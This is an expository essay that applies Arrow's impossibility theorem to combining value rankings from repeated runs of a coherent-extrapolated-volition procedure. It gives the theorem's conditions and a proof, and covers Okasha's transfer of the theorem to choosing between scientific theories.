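# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the combining of extrapolated value rankings for AI

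## Extrapolated values and why several runs give several rankings

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective preference. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950. He showed that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining several rankings of them into one can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable on their own. The theorem is usually applied to elections and committees, where each ranking comes from a voter.

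The theorem is also relevant to a proposal in AI safety that an AI should serve the values people would hold if they knew more, reasoned better and reflected for longer. Working out those values is called *value extrapolation*. An extrapolation procedure may produce a different ranking each time it runs, and these rankings must be combined before the AI can act on them.

### Why serve extrapolated values

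Yudkowsky gave the proposal its best-known form in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He wanted to know what goal to give an AI far more capable than any human.

Yudkowsky thinks any written list of goals for an AI would leave out too much. An AI that learns to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Even ten well-chosen principles would capture at most ten of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, and an AI that followed them might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty.

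Doing whatever people ask works little better. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along. This extrapolation is so short that people make it without noticing. It becomes much longer if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is how to program an AI. He would need years of education, and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask.

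People's present values may also be wrong by their own standards. In the later wiki entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence. They would have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants would have had to live with the result. Letting the AI's values drift freely would not solve this, because values can change for the worse. The Greeks needed a way to tell which changes count as improvements, and Yudkowsky offers three directions of change that count: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better.

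Yudkowsky therefore proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) in 2004. Under CEV, the AI should act on what humankind would wish if people "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they want to be, and had developed further together, so far as those wishes agree. He meant CEV as a starting procedure that could replace itself with a better one, and he warned readers that the essay was already falling behind his thinking. The wiki entry describes CEV as too difficult a target for anyone's first advanced AI.

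The proposal invites the objection that people should not be overridden for their own good. Yudkowsky accepts this objection when humans are the ones doing the overriding. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should stop there, because humans extrapolate one another badly and enjoy meddling. He thinks an AI that can predict Fred far better than any friend could calls for different precautions. Much therefore depends on whether the prediction has a definite answer. In his essay *The Meaning of Right*, he describes his present values as an approximation to those he would hold after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

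### What a run does

A *run* is one execution of a value-extrapolation procedure. It begins with a model of a person or a group. Yudkowsky leaves open how detailed the model is. It might draw on a complete readout of a brain, or only on a rough picture of someone's beliefs and desires.

The procedure then changes the model. Yudkowsky describes the ideal case as inserting new knowledge into a mind, having the person sit and think for a year, and watching what the person's opinions become after fifty years of growing up. The procedure must also settle which desires count. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The procedure finds that his real motive is hatred, that he wishes to be free of hatred, and that without it he would be horrified at the plan. It therefore discards the desire to kill Steve.

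The run has to stop at some point. A designer could fix a number of simulated years, or could wait until further learning no longer changes the person's opinions. Yudkowsky also measures how far an extrapolation has gone by its "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need a long education first. At long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky is reluctant to let long-distance values govern the world unless there is a reason for it that present people can understand.

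The last step is to ask the extrapolated Fred a question, such as what to do with an empty valley. He puts the alternatives in order, which here are to leave it wild (x), to farm it (y) or to build a town there (z). Yudkowsky does not prescribe this form of output, but Arrow's theorem is about orderings, so we assume that each run ends in one. A *ranking* is an ordering that is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of alternatives, and transitive, meaning that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. "The run ranks x above y" is shorthand for saying that the person at the end of the run does.

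### Where runs part ways

Yudkowsky uses "spread" for the ways in which an extrapolation can fail to have one predictable result. For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that no one can foresee or compute. He says the same of larger matters, remarking that if Fred's history could branch, the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs.

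Several things can send runs to different endpoints.

The order in which Fred hears arguments may affect the values he ends up with. If he hears the case for wild land first, he may make it part of how he sees himself and later regard the economic case as an excuse. If he hears the economic case first, he might become a convinced farmer who regards the case for wild land as sentiment. Wording may matter as much as order. According to the wiki entry, a person's response to learning that their preferences are inconsistent might vary "wildly" with the exact explanation.

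Yudkowsky notes that an early decision about what kind of person to be can affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. It can also narrow the range of outcomes. For example, someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

Two models of Fred can fit everything he does today and still diverge after fifty simulated years, because his present behaviour doesn't test their predictions that far ahead. A designer can't always choose the most detailed model available, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of Fred might itself be a conscious person, with a claim not to be used in this way. Yudkowsky worries that a ban on such simulations could introduce systematic biases.

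The ranking a run produces can depend on when the run stops and on the order of the procedure's steps. A ten-year run may stop while Fred is partway through a change of mind that a thirty-year run would complete. Yudkowsky would let a designer try different lengths of extrapolation and two orders of evaluation to find one that gives an answer, but he insists that the search be small.

Runs can differ in how they define extrapolation. Reasonable definitions might all lead to the same endpoint, or each might lead to its own stable endpoint, which is acceptable by that definition's own standard. Yudkowsky is not worried about the second possibility, provided all the endpoints are good.

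He also gives reasons to expect agreement. Some disputes come from factual errors or bad reasoning, which more knowledge and more time to think would correct. Hatreds conflict and cancel out, while goodwill adds up. These arguments are not based on observing extrapolation, so they leave open how much the results would diverge.

### Why make many runs

If a designer runs the extrapolation only once, chance may decide parts of the ranking. Yudkowsky jokes that he will roll thirteen dice to choose the random numbers for the AI program, then auction them as the dice that settled the fate of the species. Repeating the run shows how much chance affects the result. If 97 of 100 runs rank the wild valley above the farmed one, chance probably has little effect on that order, but if only 52 do, it may have a large effect.

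This fits Yudkowsky's account, in which the AI extrapolates a range of possibilities and estimates how widely they vary. He imagines it reporting 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78% and 82% of humanity in agreement on some proposition. He discusses predicting such figures in the abstract, and repeated runs are one concrete way to estimate them. But like any sampling method, repeated runs can't reveal an error that every run shares. If they all start from the same faulty model of Fred, even a thousand runs will repeat the fault, and their agreement will look like evidence that the result is correct.

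Once the runs are in, the AI still has one valley and several opinions about it. Suppose that three runs end as follows.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | x | x | y |
| Middle | y | z | x |
| Bottom | z | y | z |

The list of rankings, one from each run, is a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns every admissible profile into one *combined ranking*. One candidate is majority voting on each pair. In this profile, x beats y by two runs to one, x beats z by three to none, and y beats z by two to one, so the combined ranking is x, y, z. A rule that always copied Run 3 would return y, x, z.

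Because the rule is a function, the designer must fix it before seeing the profile. A designer who looked at the three rankings and then chose between the two rules would in effect be choosing what happens to the valley. Yudkowsky uses the term "gerrymandering" for the related fault of trying acceptable procedures until one suits you.

### Why one transitive ranking

The output must be a ranking without cycles, because an AI with cyclic preferences may have no best option and can be exploited. The wiki entry gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI whose combined preferences had this shape could not pick the best of the three, since for each topping there would be another it preferred. If it had the mushroom pizza, it would pay a cent to exchange it for pineapple, another cent to exchange pineapple for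 onions, and a third to exchange onions for mushrooms. It would then be back where it started with three cents less, and the same trades could be repeated. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes this weakness as dangerous enough in a powerful AI to count as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

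The argument is not conclusive. Yudkowsky points out that one can still help the person with circular tastes, for instance by asking which topping they would take from all three at once, or by finding out which they would enjoy most. Both methods use information that the pairwise preferences do not contain. An AI that has only rankings, and must choose among all the alternatives, has good reason to avoid circular combined preferences.

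### Runs of one person and runs of many

So far we have considered only Fred. CEV is about humankind, so it needs a second level of combination. Fred's runs must be combined into a result for Fred, and his result must be combined with everyone else's into a result for all.

Yudkowsky rejects, as a starting point, the idea of avoiding the second level by giving each person an AI that serves only that person's extrapolated wishes. Someone would still have to write the rules for how one person's wishes affect another's, and any mistake in those rules would be permanent because no collective procedure would exist to correct it.

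The two levels are also not fully separate. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include how people influence one another, rather than predict what each would become in isolation. A single run may then contain the whole population, and a designer has to decide whether to combine first across runs or across people, which can change the answer. In the table below, each cell shows which of x and y a person ranks higher at the end of a run.

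| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Majority for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | x | x | y | x |
| Ben | y | x | x | x |
| Cleo | y | y | y | y |
| Majority in each run | y | x | y | |

If we first take the majority across each person's three runs, x wins by two people to one. If we first take the majority across the three people in each run, y wins by two runs to one. If we pool all nine cells, y wins by five to four.

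The levels also differ in who might have a complaint. The decision will affect the lives of Ada, Ben and Cleo, and each can complain if it ignores them. Ada's three runs are attempts to find out what she would value, and it is much less clear that any run could have a complaint of its own. A condition justified by fairness among people may therefore need a different justification among runs, and there may not be one.

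lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, raised Arrow's theorem on LessWrong as a worry for CEV when different people's extrapolated preferences fail to converge, and answered that CEV can escape it, because on his reading of neuroscience the brain encodes the strength of preferences as well as their order. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* argued in 2013 that this escape fails, and pressed the theorem as an objection. In both posts the preferences belong to different people, but the theorem's mathematics is indifferent to where rankings come from, and a profile of Ada's runs alone will do as its input.

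## Arrow's theorem, its conditions and its proof for a set of runs

Majority voting on each pair worked for the earlier set of three runs because two of them put the wild valley first. It can fail when the runs end differently. Suppose Run 1 puts the wild valley (x) first, then the farm (y), then the town (z). Run 2 puts the farm first, then the town, then the wild valley. Run 3 puts the town first, then the wild valley, then the farm.

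| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | x | y | z |
| Middle | y | z | x |
| Bottom | z | x | y |

Runs 1 and 3 rank x above y, Runs 1 and 2 rank y above z, and Runs 2 and 3 rank z above x. Majority voting therefore puts x above y, y above z and z above x, each by 2 votes to 1, so it yields no favourite even though each run has one. This is a *majority cycle*. The French mathematician Condorcet described the pattern in 1785, and economists call it Condorcet's paradox.

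Adding runs does not necessarily remove the cycle. For example, if a hundred runs ended in each of the three rankings, every vote would still go the same way, 200 to 100. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) cites McGarvey's 1953 theorem that any pattern of pairwise wins and losses is the majority result of some profile with an odd number of voters. A majority cycle could therefore include any number of alternatives from three up.

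Condorcet and his contemporary Borda judged voting methods one at a time. Arrow instead listed the properties a good method should have and asked which methods have all of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

### The conditions

Let X be the set of alternatives, and let the runs be numbered 1 to n. A run may leave two alternatives tied. x Rᵢ y means that run i ranks x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y means that it ranks x strictly above y, so that x Rᵢ y holds and y Rᵢ x does not. A profile is ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩, or ⟨Rᵢ⟩ for short. The aggregation rule f turns a profile into the combined relation R, whose strict part is P. For a second profile ⟨R*ᵢ⟩, the combined relation is R*.

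Arrow's definition of a rule requires its output to be complete and transitive. Later writers usually list this requirement alongside his four conditions, making five in all.

| Requirement | In symbols | For a set of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, transitive output | For every profile in the domain and all x, y, z: x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z | The combined ranking compares every pair of alternatives and contains no cycle |
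| Unrestricted domain | The domain of f contains every list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of complete, transitive rankings of X | The rule gives a result whatever rankings the runs end in |
| Weak Pareto | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y | If every run ranks x above y, so does the combined ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | If, for every i, Rᵢ and R*ᵢ order x and y in the same way, then R and R* order x and y in the same way | The combined order of x and y depends only on how each run orders x and y |
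| Non-dictatorship | There is no run k such that, for every profile in the domain and all x, y, x Pₖ y implies x P y | No single run's strict preferences always become the combined ranking's |

The danger of exploitation is one reason to want a transitive output. Arrow's first reason was that a collective choice should be rational in the way a person's choice is. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was applying a property of individuals to groups. The objection is weaker here because the combined ranking will guide one agent, the AI.

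In the second edition of his book, Arrow argued instead that a choice should not depend on the path to it. Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973. In the base example, if the AI settles the valley's future in stages, choosing by majority within small groups of options and then among the winners, the outcome depends on the groups it starts with. If it starts with {x, y} and {y, z}, the winners are x and y, and x wins the final vote. If it starts with {x, z} and {y, z}, the winners are z and y, and y wins. If it starts with {x, y} and {x, z}, the winners are x and z, and z wins.

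Arrow imposed unrestricted domain because anyone who assumes nothing in advance about the rankings needs a rule that covers them all. Three alternatives can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three runs have 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible profiles, including the base example. Under this condition the rankings can vary, but the list of alternatives stays fixed. Arrow accepted that prior knowledge can shrink the domain. If everyone dividing a pie is known to care only about the size of their own slice, a rule need not cover the case in which someone wants less. A designer might also want the rule to accept rankings that no run produced, to test how much the result would change if one run had ended differently.

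Arrow thought weak Pareto was beyond debate except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Without it, the conditions would allow some rules that give a designer no reason to extrapolate Fred's values. A rule could ignore the runs and return x, y, z every time, or always return Run 1's ranking upside down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that both rules satisfy every other condition.

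Non-dictatorship rules out a rule that always copies Run 1, which would waste all the other runs. A dictator in Arrow's sense must get its way in every profile whenever it strictly prefers one alternative to another, but other runs may decide the order of alternatives it leaves tied. In the earlier set of three runs, majority voting returned Run 1's ranking of x, y, z. That did not make Run 1 a dictator, because in the base example the majority ranks z above x although Run 1 ranks x above z. Aanund Hylland made the same point about people in 1986, noting that someone whose preferences match the outcome in one profile may just have been on the winning side each time.

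IIA is easiest to see when the base example is rearranged by pairs. Each cell below names the alternative that a run ranks higher.

| Pair | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | y | x | x |
| y and z | y | y | z | y |
| z and x | x | z | z | z |

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) uses tables of this kind, taken from work by D'Antoni. A rule that satisfies IIA amounts to a separate function for each row. The function for the top row takes only the three entries in that row and returns x, y or a tie. Without ties, there are eight ways to fill a column, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Each run's column is a ranking, but the majority column is one of the two cycles, and majority voting doesn't check the rows against each other.

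The functions for different rows may differ, because IIA allows a rule to treat pairs differently based on what the alternatives are. For example, a designer could use majority voting for x and y but require unanimity before the AI ranks the town above anything.

Arrow defended IIA by arguing that people's preferences among the available options can be observed, but their preferences among options that society cannot have could not be. Others defend the condition as a protection against dishonest voting. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, traces this defence back to Condorcet, who complained that voters could easily manipulate Borda's method of scoring candidates by position. Borda replied that his system was only for honest men. Blin connects the complaint to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that, with three or more alternatives, every voting procedure except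 a dictatorship sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

The argument that IIA guards against dishonesty is hard to apply to a run that just reports the ranking it has reached. A more practical reason to want IIA is that the AI could compare the wild valley with the farm using only each run's view of those two options, without having to trust the runs' opinions about every other use of the land. This convenience may not be worth what the designer must give up to satisfy IIA. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Arrow notes how little anyone has written to justify the condition.

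### The theorem and the case of two alternatives

By Arrow's theorem, if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of runs (at least two), no aggregation rule can satisfy unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship and also have a complete, transitive output.

Majority voting meets every requirement except the transitive output, so the theorem generalises the base example. Livson and Prokopenko prove it in that form, showing that any rule with unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship returns a cycle for some profile, and that for some profile the cycle includes every alternative. The second result matters when the list is long. A cycle among three uses of the valley might do little harm if a fourth use ranked above all of them, but a cycle through the whole list leaves no use ranked above all the others.

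Social choice theory already considers inputs other than voters' rankings. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* treats each race in a Formula 1 season as a voter that ranks the drivers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Social Choice Theory* lists conflicting value rankings among the inputs Arrow's theorem applies to.

The impossibility does not arise with only two alternatives. Majority voting ranks x above y if x gets more votes and ties them if the votes are equal. The combined ranking is always complete, and it is transitive because a cycle needs at least three alternatives. Majority voting also meets the other four requirements if there are at least two runs. No run is then a dictator, because a run that ranks x above y loses or ties when all the others rank y above x.

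For two alternatives, there is an argument that majority voting is the only acceptable rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that gives a result for every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and responds positively to changes of vote. The last condition means that switching a vote towards x never hurts x and breaks a tie in x's favour.

If a designer broke every decision into choices between two options, each vote would give a clear result, but the base example shows that the final choice could depend on the order of the votes.

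### The proof

The proof is about which sets of runs can force a result. A set G of runs is *decisive for x over y* if the combined ranking puts x above y in every profile where all the runs in G do, however the other runs rank x and y. G is *decisive* if it is decisive for every alternative over every other. Under majority voting with three runs, any two runs form a decisive set. A dictator is a run that forms a decisive set by itself.

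A weaker notion than decisiveness makes the proof shorter. G is *almost decisive for x over y* if the combined ranking puts x above y whenever every run in G ranks x above y and every run outside G ranks y above x. This is weaker because it covers only the case where all the other runs disagree with G about x and y. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits decisive sets to Arrow and the weaker notion to the economist Amartya Sen.

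We can call the two lemmas field expansion and group contraction, following *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022). Both assume at least three alternatives, unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, IIA and a complete, transitive output, but they don't assume non-dictatorship.

#### Field expansion

The lemma is that if G is almost decisive for one alternative over another, then G is decisive for every pair.

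Suppose that G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. We first show that G is decisive for x over z. Take any profile in which every run in G ranks x above z, however the other runs rank the two. Build a new profile that keeps every run's order of x and z but moves y.

| | Runs in G | Runs outside G |
|---|---|---|
| Top | x | y |
| Below | y, then z | x and z, ordered as before |

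By unrestricted domain, the rule must produce a ranking for this new profile. Every run in G ranks x above y and every other run ranks y above x. Since G is almost decisive for that pair, the combined ranking puts x above y. Every run ranks y above z, so weak Pareto puts y above z. By transitivity, x is above z. Each run orders x and z the same way in both profiles, so by IIA the combined ranking puts x above z in the original profile too.

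A similar profile shows that G is decisive for z over y. Take any profile in which every run in G ranks z above y. Change it so that the runs in G rank z, then x, then y, and the runs outside G put x at the bottom and keep z and y in their original order. Every run now ranks z above x, so weak Pareto puts z above x in the combined ranking. G is almost decisive for x over y, so the combined ranking also puts x above y. By transitivity, z is above y. No run's order of z and y has changed, so by IIA z is also above y in the original profile.

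The two arguments let us replace either member of a pair with a third alternative, one at a time. From x over y we get x over z and z over y. From x over z we get y over z, and also x over y in the full sense. Replacing the lower member with x turns y over z into y over x, and z over y into z over x. These are all six ordered pairs of three alternatives. With more than three alternatives, we can reach any pair by repeating these replacements.

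IIA seems to let a rule treat each pair of options differently, but the lemma removes much of that freedom. Suppose that two of five runs use an unusually detailed model of Fred's attachment to the land. The designer lets those two runs settle whether the wild valley ranks above the farm, even against the other three, and uses majority voting for every other pair. IIA allows this. But if the rule also meets weak Pareto and always returns a transitive ranking, those two runs must prevail on every other pair too, including farm against town.

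#### Group contraction

The lemma is that a decisive set with two or more runs always contains a smaller decisive set.

The base example shows why. Suppose that Runs 1 and 2 together are decisive. Both rank y above z, so the combined ranking must too. If the rule puts x above z, it agrees with Run 1 alone, since Runs 2 and 3 rank z above x. If it doesn't, then z is at least as high as x, and because y is above z, transitivity puts y above x. The rule then agrees with Run 2 alone, since Runs 1 and 3 rank x above y.

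In general, split a decisive set G into two non-empty parts, G₁ and G₂. Let the runs in G₁ rank the alternatives x, y, z, those in G₂ rank them y, z, x, and all runs outside G rank them z, x, y. This is the base example with groups in place of single runs, and Starr and Moon (2010) use the same profile in their course notes. Unrestricted domain allows this profile. Since G is decisive, the combined ranking puts y above z. Because the combined ranking is complete, there are two cases.

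- The combined ranking puts x above z. Only the runs in G₁ rank x above z, and all the others rank z above x. By IIA, x will be above z in every profile with this pattern, so G₁ is almost decisive for x over z. Field expansion makes G₁ decisive.
- The combined ranking puts z above x or ties them. Since y is above z, transitivity puts y above x. Only the runs in G₂ rank y above x. By IIA, G₂ is almost decisive for y over x, and field expansion makes G₂ decisive.

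#### From all the runs to one

By weak Pareto, the set of all n runs is decisive. By group contraction, any decisive set with at least two runs contains a smaller decisive set. Each application of group contraction removes at least one run, so after at most n − 1 applications a single decisive run remains. The combined ranking always matches that run's strict preferences, which contradicts non-dictatorship and completes the proof.

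This last stage needs the number of runs to be finite, since with infinitely many runs the shrinking might never reach a single run.

The proof shows that there is a dictator but not which run it is. The designer may not have intended one, since a dictator follows from requiring both that the rule behave sensibly on each pair and that it always give a transitive ranking.

The proof uses every requirement, and none is redundant, because for each one some rule in the table below meets the other four. The Borda count orders alternatives by the total points they earn for their position in each run's ranking. Rankings are single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed on one line so that, on each side of its favourite, each run ranks them lower the further away they are.

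| Requirement | Its work in the proof | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Makes the constructed profiles admissible | Majority voting, for an odd number of runs with varied single-peaked rankings |
| Weak Pareto | Makes the set of all runs decisive, and places the third alternative in field expansion | One fixed ranking for every profile |
| IIA | Carries a result from one profile to all those with the same pattern on a pair | The Borda count |
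| Complete, transitive output | Links two comparisons to give a third, and supplies the two cases in group contraction | Majority voting |
| Non-dictatorship | Gives the final contradiction | Copying Run 1 |

Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, notes that field expansion requires only *quasi-transitivity*, which means that strict preferences are transitive although ties may not be. Group contraction requires full transitivity. When z ties with x, its proof concludes that y is above x because y is above z and z is level with x, and this step fails if ties need not carry over. Under a rule that is only quasi-transitive, a set of runs that prevails on one pair therefore still prevails on all pairs, by field expansion, but the decisive set need not shrink to one run.

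The proof needs at least three alternatives, because field expansion and group contraction both place a third alternative between or beside the other two.

### Two readings of independence

Arrow's condition differs from what the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" suggests. In the 2011 post on CEV, lukeprog uses the name for another criterion: if a group of extrapolated people prefers A to B and a new option C appears, the group should still prefer A to B, whatever it thinks of C. This criterion, which we can call *menu independence*, compares two lists of alternatives, whereas Arrow's condition keeps the list fixed and compares two profiles.

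Suppose that a landslide makes the town impossible after all three runs have finished. No run's ranking has changed, and menu independence requires the combined order of the wild valley and the farm to stay the same. Now suppose instead that there was no landslide, but that Run 3 had ranked the town last instead of first, still with the wild valley above the farm. Arrow's condition requires the combined order of the wild valley and the farm to be the same as with Run 3's actual ranking.

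Arrow himself contributed to the confusion between the two conditions. He illustrated his condition with an election in which a candidate dies after the votes are in, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But the voters' preferences have not changed, so there is only one profile. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another, although Bordes and Tideman later defended Arrow's reading. Blin calls the example irrelevant to the condition as Arrow stated it, and suggests that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name.

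A rule can satisfy Arrow's condition but not menu independence, or the reverse. For example, a designer might use majority voting when only the wild valley and the farm are on the list, and copy Run 1's ranking when the town is on it too. Both rules satisfy Arrow's condition. But if Run 1 ranks the wild valley above the farm and Runs 2 and 3 disagree, the farm wins when there are two options and adding the town puts the wild valley ahead of it, which violates menu independence.

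The opposite can happen if the designer scores a master list of options once, giving points for position as the Borda count does, and then crosses off whatever turns out to be impossible. Crossing off the town doesn't change the order of the others, so menu independence holds. Arrow's condition fails, because if a run moved the town from below the farm to between the wild valley and the farm, the farm would lose a point, which could reverse the combined order of the valley and the farm.

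The master list works because the AI keeps using the runs' opinions of the town after the town has become impossible. Suppose instead that a rule may use only the runs' rankings of the options still on the list, and that menu independence must hold for every list. Then Arrow's condition follows. By menu independence, the combined order of x and y on the full list is the same as when they are the only two options, and in that case the rule can use only how each run orders x and y. Read this way, lukeprog's criterion does bring in Arrow's theorem, although it is not the condition Arrow wrote down.

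Both demands also assume that a run would rank x and y the same way whatever other options were available, which may be false. Blin discusses an example from Luce and Raiffa. A diner who knows nothing about a restaurant chooses steak over spaghetti as the safer order. On hearing that lobster is available, the diner takes it as a sign of a good kitchen and switches to spaghetti. Similarly, if a simulated Fred learned that a town was possible, he might infer that a road and a water supply were within reach and move the farm above the wild valley. The new option would have changed his order of x and y, and Arrow's condition would not limit how the combined order responded. A designer who gave different runs different lists of options could mistake this effect for a real disagreement about the valley.

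## Okasha's transfer of the theorem from voters to criteria for scientific theories

Arrow's theorem holds wherever the rankings come from, so the philosopher Samir Okasha could apply it to the choice between scientific theories in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011). Scientists want a theory to be accurate, simple and wide in scope, but the best theory by one standard may be the worst by another. Okasha treated each standard as a voter and asked whether any acceptable rule could combine their rankings. He had to check whether each of Arrow's conditions still made sense when the voters were not people, and the same question arises for extrapolation runs.

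### Kuhn's thesis that there is no algorithm

Okasha started from a claim by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In a postscript to the second edition, Kuhn said that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories, meaning a rule that takes the rival theories and the evidence and returns a choice. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to devise a rule for identifying which hypothesis a body of data best confirms, and many philosophers thought he had failed.

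In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn names five criteria that scientists share. A theory should be accurate, with consequences that agree with experiments and observations. It should be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than the observations that prompted it. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. It should be fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or new relationships among known ones.

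These criteria can conflict. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred system until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary earth to explain why stones fall and why clouds move slowly. Copernicus's system was simpler in that it needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the motions, while Ptolemy's needed two, but predicting a planet's position took about as much labour in either system.

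The last comparison shows that a single criterion can be ambiguous. Okasha responds by splitting simplicity into two criteria, economy of mathematics and ease of computation, each of which gives a clear order. Splitting leaves more criteria to weigh against one another, so he considers weighting the deeper difficulty.

Kuhn thought no one had made progress on the weighting problem. Two scientists could accept the same criteria and evidence, weight the criteria differently, and choose different theories without either being irrational. Each would in effect have their own algorithm, and nothing would single out one as correct.

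### Criteria as voters

Okasha turns Kuhn's problem into Arrow's by treating each criterion as a voter. The relation "is at least as simple as" ranks the rival theories, and accuracy, consistency, scope and fruitfulness each provide a ranking too. Together, these rankings form a profile. A *theory choice rule* takes this profile and returns one overall ranking of the theories, so it is formally the same as an aggregation rule.

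Scope doesn't fit Arrow's framework perfectly, because it may not rank every pair of theories. If a theory's scope is the set of all its logical consequences, then one theory has more scope than another only when its set contains the other's, and often neither does. Okasha regards a complete ranking by scope as a reasonable idealisation, no worse than assuming that a person can compare every pair of options. He also mentions that incomparable theories could be counted as tied. The resulting ranking is only quasi-transitive, but Arrow's theorem still holds when the input rankings are quasi-transitive, though not when the output ranking is allowed to be.

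For example, a scientist might have to choose between three climate models. Model A reproduces past temperatures best, Model B has the simplest equations, and Model C covers the widest range of phenomena.

| | Accuracy | Simplicity | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Bottom | C | A | B |

Majority voting among the criteria produces the same cycle as in the base example, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

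Weighting the criteria does not help if the rule still compares the models pair by pair. Suppose accuracy gets two votes and the other two criteria get one each. A beats B by three votes to one and B beats C by three to one, but A and C tie at two each, so the result is not transitive. If accuracy gets three votes, the ranking is A, B, C, but accuracy then outvotes the other two criteria on every pair and is a dictator.

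### Okasha's case for each condition

Okasha defends unrestricted domain because he thinks a rule should give a result however the criteria rank the theories. He allows an exception where two criteria are linked. If every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy, for example, the ranking by simplicity would be the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, and many profiles could never occur. He doubted that such trade-offs always hold. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha conceded a separate objection from Michael Morreau, that the ranking of given theories by simplicity could not have been different, but replied that the impossibility may still hold on a smaller domain.

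Okasha finds weak Pareto undeniable. A theory that is simpler, more accurate, more fruitful and better than its rival in every other respect must rank above it. This argument does not appeal to what anyone wants. If the criteria cover everything that makes a theory good, and one theory is better on all of them, its rival cannot be better in any other way that matters.

Okasha defends non-dictatorship on the grounds that every criterion on the list is relevant. If simplicity were the dictator, a theory could never rank above a slightly simpler one, however great its accuracy or scope. His defense therefore depends on the claim that the other criteria matter for their own sake, which some philosophers of science reject.

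Okasha explains independence of irrelevant alternatives with two theories, T₁ and T₂. Suppose T₁ is simpler and has greater scope, while T₂ is more accurate. If the rule ranks T₁ above T₂ in this case, it must do so whenever the criteria rank the two theories in the same way, whatever other theories are available and however they score. He thinks this captures the idea that irrelevant factors should not affect a rational choice.

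The example also shows how much the condition demands when the rule receives only rankings. The rule must give the same answer whether T₂ is slightly more accurate than T₁ or a hundred times more accurate, though a working scientist would surely want to know which.

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, defends independence by imagining a scientist who prefers the second of two theories, then switches to the first after a colleague mentions a third and the scientist considers it. Boyer-Kassem rightly finds this reversal odd, but it violates menu independence rather than Arrow's own independence condition.

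### Too many rules or none

If Arrow's conditions hold for theories, his theorem implies that no rule for choosing among three or more theories is acceptable. Kuhn also said there is "no algorithm" for theory choice, but he meant that many rules are acceptable. He thought minimal standards exclude only some rules, such as one that prefers a theory that its rival beats on every criterion.

Both views conflict with Carnap's ideal that two rational people with the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. If there are too many rules, philosophers can look for further standards to narrow them down, or accept that rational scientists may use different rules. But if there are none, further standards only make matters worse, and scientists have no acceptable rule to use. Okasha therefore considers Arrow's result a greater threat to the rationality of science than Kuhn's thesis.

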